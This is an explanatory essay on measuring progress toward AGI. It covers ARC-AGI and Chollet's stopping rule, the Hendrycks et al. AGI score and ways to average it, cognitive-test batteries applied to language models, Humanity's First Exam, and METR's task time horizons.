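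The same issue arose with the second version. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that people typically score around 50 percent on it. So AI passed the average person on both tests well before its scores neared the maximum. With OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 scored only about ten points below the average tester on the public games.

A stricter standard for AI can still be reasonable, because ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and that includes each game if some ordinary people can learn it. But no single person has all of those skills. A system that scores 100 percent has outdone nearly everyone in the study, so ARC Prize's threshold for these games is well above the median adult's performance.

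### Chollet's stopping rule

In December 2024, Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He and his colleagues repeat this rule, which explains why ARC Prize keeps replacing its test. Each new version is an attempt to show that such tasks still exist.

Under this rule, a single task of this kind is enough to show that AGI has not arrived, but no number of failed attempts to create one can prove that it has, because somebody may still think of one. This version of the undecidable threshold depends only on the fact that nobody can search through every possible task, and requires no theorem about computer programs.

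Scientists accept many claims of this form anyway. Nobody can prove that no perpetual motion machine will ever work, but scientists accept it because enough people have tried and failed to build one. Similarly, people could agree in advance on a panel of good designers, a budget, a time limit and a definition of "easy", and accept that AGI had arrived if the panel found no task that was easy for people but that the AI failed. The statistics of random sampling apply only loosely, because designers copy one another's ideas and learn from their failures. The effort would have to be substantial. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize set up its own game studio, tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, and kept 135 of the games.

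The definition of "easy" would probably cause the most trouble. If a task counts as easy when two people in ten can do it, designers have far more tasks to choose from than if nine in ten must be able to do it. It also matters which kinds of tasks are allowed. Most adults can fold laundry or watch children in a playground, and if physical tasks like these count, designers can easily find one that current machines can't do. ARC Prize restricts itself to abstract tasks on a screen. For Humanity's First Exam, published in November 2026, Google researchers searched more widely for questions that people find easy.

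The rule also covers only tasks that people find easy, so a machine that proved theorems no mathematician could prove would still not be AGI if it failed one simple puzzle. This follows from defining AGI by the human range of skills. AI could therefore be far more powerful than people in most respects and still not count as AGI under Chollet's rule.

### Do shorter lives mean a closing gap?

Each version has lasted for less time than the one before. AI took about five years to score above 85 percent on the first, at most fifteen months on the second and, with the Provider Adapter, just over five months on the third. If every future version lasted a third as long as its predecessor, even infinitely many of them would last less than three months in total, and after that nobody could make a test that AI did not pass at once.

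Three data points can't support such a forecast, and they aren't independent. ARC-AGI-1 attracted little money at first, with a prize of $20,000 in 2020 compared with more than $1 million in 2024. It went unsolved for so long mostly because models couldn't yet reason. All three versions were solved within two years of the arrival of models that could.

Solving a version of the test quickly also shows only how fast AI closes a gap that somebody has pointed out, not how many gaps remain. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, an article in The Decoder, described the first two versions as effectively saturated. That month ARC Prize released a third, on which no leading model scored above 1 percent. The designers could still find a task that AI could barely do. If gaps were becoming rare, one would expect models to score higher on new versions at release.

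How hard the tests are for people is better evidence. A puzzle in the first version took a person about 30 seconds, one in the second about five minutes, and an attempt at a game in the third about seven minutes. Success rates fell from 97 or 98 percent for the two people who tested the first version to about half on the second and 42 percent on the public games of the third. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the groups of testers differed and finishing every level of a game is harder than solving one puzzle. Still, they suggest that designers have had to make tasks harder for people in order to keep finding ones that AI fails. This would be expected if Chollet's rule were getting closer to being satisfied.

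### Why saturation was not enough, and what comes next

ARC Prize celebrated Astra's result as a "major milestone" but declined to call the model AGI. It repeated its warning, made when ARC-AGI-3 launched, that saturating the benchmark would not be proof of AGI. Its reason is that the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is complex and open-ended.

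A critic could call this moving the goalposts, and some of ARC Prize's earlier statements give grounds for the charge. On its preview page for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize wrote that "we can declare the arrival of AGI" once an artificial system matches people's learning efficiency. Astra did so by ARC Prize's chosen measure. But the statement concerned learning in general, and the games cover only a small part of what people learn. ARC Prize had also announced beforehand that new versions would follow. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), based on an interview with Knoop on launch day, mentions plans for yearly releases through version 5. Critics of chess programs, by contrast, decided that chess required no thought only after a machine had won. Still, if each version is to be replaced, no score on any version of ARC-AGI can establish when AGI arrives.

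Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. The test targets what the organizers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require a new idea and not just applying known ones. ARC Prize has also said it is considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself better.

Such a test may not fit Chollet's rule. Most people find it hard to invent something new, and hardly any could improve an AI system. If the fourth version uses tasks that most people fail, AI's failure on it would show only that AI lacks an ability most people also lack, not that the gap in the rule is still open. ARC Prize would then be comparing AI with the best human minds instead of ordinary ones. The designers could avoid this by finding small acts of invention that most people find easy, such as making up a game for a bored child. If they succeed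 and leading models score near zero at launch, the gap will be as wide as it was in March 2026.

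## The AGI score: measuring distance from a well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to set the end point in advance in *A Definition of AGI*, whereas ARC Prize keeps replacing its test. They define AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They list the abilities such an adult has and score AI systems on them from 0 to 100 percent, with 100 percent meaning AGI. The 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for language models.

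### The theory behind the ten abilities

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which has shaped almost all major individually administered intelligence tests since around 2000. The theory rests on a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. Suppose people who are good at repeating strings of digits also tend to be good at repeating lists of words, but are no better than others at rotating shapes in their heads. A psychologist would infer that the digit and word tests draw on a shared ability. CHC theory arranges abilities in three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom, broad ones such as reasoning above them, and general intelligence at the top.

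Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the middle layer into ten abilities and, to reward breadth, gave each a tenth of the total score. They left out physical skills. They also left out economic value, noting that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. The table gives an example of each ability and the percentage of its points that two OpenAI models earned.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
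|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
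| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 30 | 30 |
| **AGI score (average)** | | **27** | **57** |

The framework specifies tasks rather than a dataset, so anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This guards against saturation and leaked answers. But because only the list of abilities is fixed, the tests can change, and two careful graders may give the same system different scores.

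### From 27 to 57 percent, and since

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, including seven for reasoning and six each for mathematics and hearing. It gained nothing in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Both models stopped learning when their training ended, and they started each session afresh.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such gaps with "capability contortions". For example, a model with a large context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) can reread a whole project instead of remembering it, and a model that invents facts can look them up. The researchers think these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality, and that rereading everything becomes impractical when a project lasts days or weeks.

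The choice of harness therefore matters here as much as it did for ARC-AGI-3. Storage is worth 10 points and avoiding invented facts is worth 4, so if a grader gave full credit for saved notes and internet searches, GPT-5's score could rise from 57 to as much as 71 without any change to the model. Hendrycks and colleagues have a reasonable case for withholding some of that credit, since looking up a saved grocery list is much easier than learning a job over several months. But a system that could reliably learn a job by keeping notes would have the ability that matters, whether or not those notes were classed as memory.

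In August 2026, the official page of Hendrycks and colleagues listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although newer models had been released. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory if it had a good harness, but doubted that it would reach 100 percent. Newer models would probably earn some of the points that GPT-5 lost. For example, GPT-5 lost two points for induction, an ability that ARC-AGI's puzzles test, and newer models solve nearly all the puzzles in the first two versions of ARC-AGI.

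In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) went through the gaps one by one and expected ordinary engineering to close most of them. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o had scored 43.8 percent and GPT-5 scored 70.8, against a human average of 88.9. The exception was long-term memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough comparable to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model with an AGI score above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article, he said he was more confident in this forecast after seeing newer models.

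### How the averaging rule changes the distance

GPT-5's ten scores add up to 570, for an average of 57. Because this is an ordinary average, high scores can offset low ones. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90 percent overall with no long-term memory storage at all, and would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the overall score.

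Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the total itself should penalize imbalance. The proposal uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0, the formula is replaced by its limit, the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. For a system with two abilities, scored at 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean 30, the harmonic mean 18 and the minimum 10.

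Fourati's coherence measure is the average height of the curve M(p) between p = −1 and p = 1. A system with the same score in every ability gets that score under every rule, so its curve is flat. GPT-5's curve falls steeply because a single zero makes the product of all ten scores zero. The last column of the table below shows GPT-5's results if it scored 30 percent on long-term memory storage and its other scores stayed the same, a case Fourati also considers.

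| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with memory storage at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27 | 57 | 60 |
| Coherence measure | 7 | 24 | 54 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The improvement in memory would add only three points to the AGI score. But it would more than double the coherence measure, making it look as if AI had suddenly covered much of the remaining distance.

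The rules also lead to different projected dates. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. A straight line through their AGI scores reaches 100 percent in early 2029, while a line through their coherence scores reaches it in about 2036. Two points are far too few for a forecast, but both lines use the same test results, so the seven-year difference comes entirely from the scoring rules.

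Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 percent for GPT-5, not zero, because the calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number so the formulas don't break down. It also starts from an earlier AGI score of 58. The 16 percent has little meaning, because making the tiny number a thousand times smaller would cut the result to 8 percent. The coherence measure is much less sensitive to this choice, and would be about 22 percent instead of 24 with true zeros.

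Fourati also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's 24 percent than to 58 percent. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by accident. The best ARC-AGI-2 score has also since passed 95 percent, which is little evidence that models' weakest abilities have caught up.

Penalizing imbalance still makes sense, because an assistant that forgets every instruction overnight can't do most long jobs, however well it writes. But how much a weakness matters depends on the job (translating a letter requires no memory of last week), and no exponent can account for that.

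### A ladder and a profile

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks AI systems by how well they perform compared with people skilled at the task. As Todd explains, "Competent" means matching the 50th percentile of skilled people over a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "Expert" means matching the 90th. This is a demanding comparison because skilled people can be far better at a task than most adults. The median French translator, for example, knows far more French than the median adult.

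The paper placed the language models of its time at the first level, "Emerging AGI". According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, it reserved "Competent AGI" for the level that matches most earlier ideas of AGI, so whether a system is AGI becomes a yes-or-no question again at the second level.

DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, profiles how a system compares with people in each of ten faculties, without combining the results into a total score. A system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness. One above the median in all ten matches at least half the sample in each, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten matches almost anyone. Even then, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, since no sample captures everything people can do. They illustrate the framework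 with hypothetical systems, so it does not yet show where any real system stands.

Their method effectively judges generality by the lowest score, the strictest of the rules above. Most people would fail it too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, which is fairly typical, only about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten (assuming normally distributed scores).

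The AGI score has a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 percent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not someone with only a college degree. Burnell and colleagues cite the score as an example of existing efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. A simple remedy would be to give the whole battery to a few hundred well-educated adults. If they averaged 85 percent, a machine that scored 85 with the same pattern of results would match them, but the scale would still place it 15 points short of AGI.

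### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

A psychologist can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities are correlated in known ways. For example, someone who remembers a word list well will probably remember a story well too. Machines' abilities may not be correlated in the same ways. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) asks whether applying CHC theory to language models is a category error.

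*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 freely available language models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. In a word-list test used to study memory, people recalled an average of 7.2 of the 16 words on the first attempt and improved with repetition. The models recalled 13.5 on their first attempt and then got slightly worse. The list stayed visible in the models' input, so the test measured their ability to copy.

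In another task, the participant sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Models wrongly reported a match for ordinary non-matching letters 33 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for people, although the earlier letters were still in view. Models were also better than people at repeating nine digits in order (75 percent against 33) but worse at repeating three digits backward (61 percent against 96), a combination that would be very strange in a person.

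Hou and colleagues then tested whether psychologists' categories, such as working memory and cognitive control, help predict a model's results. They first predicted the results from the model's general performance, then added its scores on other tasks in the same category. This reduced the prediction error by only 3 percent, which could easily be chance, and about 15 percent of random groupings did at least as well. In simulated data with categories about as strong as those in people, random groupings rarely did as well as the real ones, so the method could probably have detected such categories if the models had them.

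These results are a good reason not to infer a model's working memory from one or two tasks. They are less damaging to the AGI score, which measures what a system can do, not how. If a system can do every task on the list, it doesn't matter whether the tasks form natural groups. Hendrycks and colleagues also avoid testing long-term memory with a list that is still on the screen, because their example questions are about conversations from earlier in the day or the day before.

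Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, and no people took the text versions of the tasks to provide a direct comparison. The largest models they tested did much better than the others on some tasks. On one that requires naming a color label while ignoring a conflicting word, the models' error rate exceeded people's by 32 percentage points, but by only 4 among the nine largest. The largest models were no better at avoiding false matches in the letter task. Researchers would need to repeat the study with the leading models of late 2026 to know which differences remain.

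### The choice of weights

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is not the only reasonable choice. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20 percent of the total, and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40 percent equally, GPT-5 would score 74. If long-term memory storage counted for 30 percent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, it would score 44. The same test results could therefore place GPT-5 either 26 or 56 points from AGI, depending on the weights.

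No weighting is correct for every purpose. An employer might weight abilities by their use in a given job, while a psychologist might weight them by how well they predict other abilities. At least nobody chose equal weights to suit a particular model.

### Is there a general factor in AI?

A single score would be easier to defend if one underlying factor explained most of the differences between models. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests are positively correlated. The factor they share, known as g, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores.

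Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Among 19 models with results on five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation. Much of that is because newer models tend to be better at everything, just as shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children because both increase with age. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor still accounted for 77 percent. In an earlier study of 591 models, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found 66 percent.

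The "fall" in the title is the decline in the factor's share across three periods, measured on four benchmarks. The share was 92 percent among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among those from the next six months, and 64 percent among those released after that. Krakauer suggests that reasoning models have introduced a second dimension, which separates extended problem-solving from broad recall, and concludes that AI is becoming more diverse instead of moving toward AGI.

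The evidence for this is thin. The last period contains only four models, so the first factor has to account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are unrelated. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. When the analysis adds models one at a time instead of splitting them into periods, the first factor's share of the variation on those benchmarks stays above 90 percent. Saturation may also contribute, because correlations become unstable when most scores are bunched near the maximum.

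The result also depends heavily on the tests. On the 13 human tasks that Hou and colleagues used, the main factor accounted for only 39 percent of the variation among models and was closely related to model size.

Even a real decline in the general factor wouldn't show that AI was moving away from AGI, because the factor describes how models differ, not how capable they are. If three models scored 10, 20 and 30 percent on every test, one factor would explain all the variation, though none would be close to AGI. If all three scored 100 percent on every test, there would be no variation and therefore no factor. A weaker factor would, however, make a single score less informative, because two models with the same total could have very different strengths.

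### An end point or only a distance?

Most of these disputes about arithmetic don't affect a score of 100 percent. A system with full marks in all ten abilities scores 100 percent under any weights and any of the averaging rules, and no other system does if every ability carries some weight. The AGI score therefore defines the end point more clearly than the distance to it, although the published scores of 27 and 57 percent get most of the attention.

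The end point is not yet fully defined, because graders would need to agree beforehand on what counts as passing each task and which tools a system may use. Todd suspects that a perfect score would not be enough for AGI, because some important abilities are hard to test. He may be right, but anyone who wants to add abilities should name them before a system reaches 100 percent. Marcus and his coauthors have published a threshold, which would make it harder for them to raise it later. If a system met it and they accepted the result, the moving-threshold version of the claim would be much weaker.

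If the scores for long-term memory storage stayed at zero while everything else improved, that would be the best evidence here for the levelling-off version. Scores from two models released before September 2025 aren't enough to show such a pattern, particularly since developers had only begun to concentrate on the problem.

Even if everyone accepts the weights, the percentage can mislead as a measure of distance, because some points are harder to earn than others. Khoja and Hiscott expected routine work to supply most of the points GPT-5 was missing, but they expected the points for memory storage to require a breakthrough. Khoja's forecast of a score above 95 percent also falls short of 100 percent. A system could reach that score with full marks in nine abilities and slightly more than half the points for long-term memory storage.

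## Humanity's First Exam and task time horizons: how much the last few percent matter

A system that gets each step of a job right 98 percent of the time will finish 13 percent of jobs that have 100 steps, if nobody catches its mistakes. At 99.9 percent per step, it would finish 90 percent of them. Small differences between scores near the top of a scale can therefore mean large differences in what a system can do on its own.

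### How Google researchers built the exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people can usually answer in a minute or two. In one, the model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

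The researchers drew up a list of basic skills from failures that people had shared on social media. They then wrote new questions for each skill and kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a leading model's failure had to look absurd. For each of the 321 questions that met these conditions, they changed details such as names or layout to try to produce four variants that at least one of seven models also failed. They succeeded for all but six of the questions.

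Four people attempted each original question with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. Kelly and colleagues dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved, removed others that were ambiguous or had wrong answer keys, and cut one variant from each remaining set. That left 136 families of four related questions.

### One try and sixteen tries

Each model answered each question six times. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six would all be correct. If a model got five of the six right, its accuracy on that question is 83 percent, but its chance of four correct answers is 5/15, or 33 percent. They then multiplied these chances for the four questions in a family to get the probability that all 16 drawn answers would be right. A model with one wrong answer among a family's 24 therefore scores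 96 percent for accuracy and 33 percent for consistency.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on four tries at one question | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
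| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models average 86 percent on the last measure. Each gets at least one of the 16 answers right in essentially every family, so Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability. This test of ability is lenient, because a model that could read one sign but never another would pass it.

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors seem to come more from a few missing abilities than from carelessness. If its errors were random, it would get all 16 answers to a question right only about 70 percent of the time (0.978^16). It does much better because its errors are concentrated in about 2 percent of the questions, which it gets wrong almost every time. Four tries instead of one raise its score only from 97.8 to 97.9 percent. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from questions a model always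 fails, and the rest from questions it sometimes gets right.

People averaged 90.8 percent on the original questions in the final exam, and 12 of the 18 models scored higher on a single try. Nobody measured how consistent people were. If their errors were independent, people trying each question once would get all four in a family right 68 percent of the time. The exam therefore shows that leading models are unreliable by an absolute standard, but not that they are less reliable than people.

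### Does the choice of questions bias the results?

Selecting questions that models had failed makes the models look worse than they would in everyday use. Suppose a model fails one ordinary question in 1,000, and fails it every time. It would score zero on a test made only of such questions. Kelly and colleagues therefore say that the exam is not a uniform sample of everyday queries.

Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing questions, so the first rounds of selection did not depend on those models' failures. The final round partly did, because Kelly and colleagues used answers from models they were evaluating to audit the questions and choose which variant to drop from each family. Models also share weaknesses. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 failed the same variant, while hardly any had trouble with the other three. Newer models are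 therefore more likely to fail questions that older models failed than to fail ordinary ones.

Of the seven models used for selection, three were from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The exam was therefore less likely to test weaknesses peculiar to OpenAI's models, which may have helped those models in the ranking.

The filter for human success, by contrast, raised the human score. Before Kelly and colleagues applied it, people averaged only 80.3 percent. They did worst on mathematical and verbal questions, and three out of four named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. An exam of questions that people failed and models could answer would presumably make people look unreliable.

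The bias matters less when comparing models released after the researchers wrote the questions. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 in mid-November. Over those 11 weeks, the shortfall on the strictest measure fell from 16.6 to 7.6 percent. The margins of error overlap, but the drop doesn't suggest that progress is levelling off.

### Why pictures cause most of the failures

About 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. This is partly because 58 percent of the questions include a picture, but those questions were also harder for the models. The nine best models got all 16 answers right in 83 to 97 percent of text-only families and 64 to 89 percent of families with pictures.

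People found the visual questions the easiest. Across 19 categories with enough questions to compare, people tended to do worse where models did better (a correlation of −0.64). Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67 to 70 percent on visual ones.

Newer models have improved on the visual questions, so the earlier results are not evidence for a plateau in perception. GPT-6 Astra scored 74 percent for consistency, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90 percent.

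Kelly and colleagues expect the reliability people want from AI to rise as AI improves. They call it "a moving target" and think it will eventually cover tasks that are hard for people, such as challenging mathematics. If that happens, a model could fall short of "basic" reliability by failing questions that most people can't answer. One version of the claim that AGI will never be reached relies on a threshold that moves in this way, although here the researchers announced the change in advance.

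### METR's time horizon

The nonprofit METR measures how success declines as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, has an AI agent attempt each task six times, and fits a curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and k controls how quickly that chance falls as t increases. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

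Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the task time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up.

| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
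| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week | |

The figures for Opus come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and those for Mythos from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's November 20 update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new estimate for Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

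The wide intervals reflect a shortage of long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier suite took people 16 hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, relying on estimates for the rest. The November update added longer tasks. The speed of progress is better established than the level AI has reached, because errors in the human times affect it less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation tested, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

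### From 50 to 80 percent

Someone delegating a job usually needs better than even odds of success. METR also publishes 80 percent horizons, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figure for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, which is about 18 percent of the model's 50 percent horizon of 137 minutes.

For comparison, suppose an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of success would then halve each time the task got longer by h, so P(t) = 2^(−t/h). It would succeed 80 percent of the time at t = 0.32h, which for GPT-5 would be 44 minutes. The table extends both curves to other success rates. Only the 50 and 80 percent figures in the last column come from METR, and the rest follow from the formula with k = 0.81.

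| Success rate | Horizon with constant risk | Horizon on METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.3 hours | 12.5 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 29 seconds |

The measured ratio means that GPT-5's success rate fell more gradually with task length than constant risk would predict. It failed more of the short tasks and completed more of the very long ones than its 50 percent horizon would suggest.

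A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the risk of failure is constant within each task, but half the tasks have a 50 percent horizon of one hour and the other half a horizon of eight hours. Over the whole set, the 50 percent horizon is 2 hours 25 minutes and the 80 percent horizon is 37 minutes, a ratio of 0.26. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So even with unlimited retries and a perfect checker, it could complete only about two-thirds of them.

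The exact ratio is uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon lies in this range, where a small change in a model's success rate can greatly change its horizon. Huxiu's article *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), on why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI, gives horizons of 12 hours and 70 minutes, a ratio of only 0.10. It attributes them to GPT-6, but METR also gives 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so the figures may belong to that older model.

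METR does not publish 99 percent horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If design errors made 2 percent of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent could never reach 99 percent. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50 and 80 percent trends are very similar. If the ratio between two horizons stays fixed, requiring more reliability delays AI in reaching a given task length but does not prevent it from getting there. At a ratio of 0.18, the 80 percent horizon is about two and a half doublings behind the 50 percent horizon, or nine months at the current pace.

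### When a growing horizon reaches a limit

If a task time horizon starts at H and doubles every T months, it reaches length L after T × log₂(L/H) months. Steady doubling therefore passes any fixed length in finite time, but the horizon never becomes infinite.

If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, all the doublings together take T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T, so the horizon passes every finite length before a definite date. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent longer, the horizon still passes every finite length, but more slowly. The table starts from 40 hours, with a first doubling of 3.6 months, and illustrates the arithmetic rather than forecasting.

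| Task length | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 16 months | 26 months |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 39 months | 25 months | 66 months |
| A thousand careers | 75 months | 32 months | 229 months |
| Infinite | never | 36 months | never |

If human-level AI is defined by what one person can do, it needs only a finite time horizon, because nobody can complete a task longer than their own working life. Combining short tasks doesn't raise that limit, since METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. AI would eventually reach this threshold even if each doubling of its time horizon took longer than the last.

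The horizon would level off only if the total number of doublings were limited. If a 40-hour horizon doubled in the first year, grew by half a doubling in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, it would approach two doublings, or 160 hours (about a month's work), without reaching that limit. METR does not fit a levelling-off curve to its data because it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. Such a curve looks exponential at first, so small changes in the data could produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

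*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Faisal's doubling time of 3.6 months still works out to tenfold growth a year.

People also fail more often as METR's tasks get longer, so the LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares AI with the people METR tested instead of with a fixed success rate. On METR's fitted curve, people would complete only about 3 percent of tasks that take a month, so requiring a machine to complete 50 percent would be far stricter than requiring it to be as reliable as people. The 3 percent figure is a large extrapolation, because METR had timed people only on tasks shorter than a day.

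The post calculates the task length at which an AI's success rate curve crosses the human one. GPT-5 was more reliable than the people METR tested on tasks up to about 4.5 hours. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 fell almost as slowly as the human one, so the two crossed at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The post warns against taking this figure literally. If better-motivated people did twice as well on the longest tasks, the crossing point would fall to 36 minutes. The calculation still shows that an AI can overtake people at every task length by a definite date, even if its 50 percent horizon remains finite.

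### The tasks that would be left over

A computer can check the answers to METR's tasks, but it can't check much of the work humans do. The mathematician David Bachman (profbachman) argues from this difference that AI will never do every task. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for good results. If the rewards are inconsistent, a model learns to produce something average. Programmers can agree on whether code works, but there is no agreed standard for fine art, so Bachman expects AI will always struggle to reach a human level there.

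The November update gives some support for this view. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

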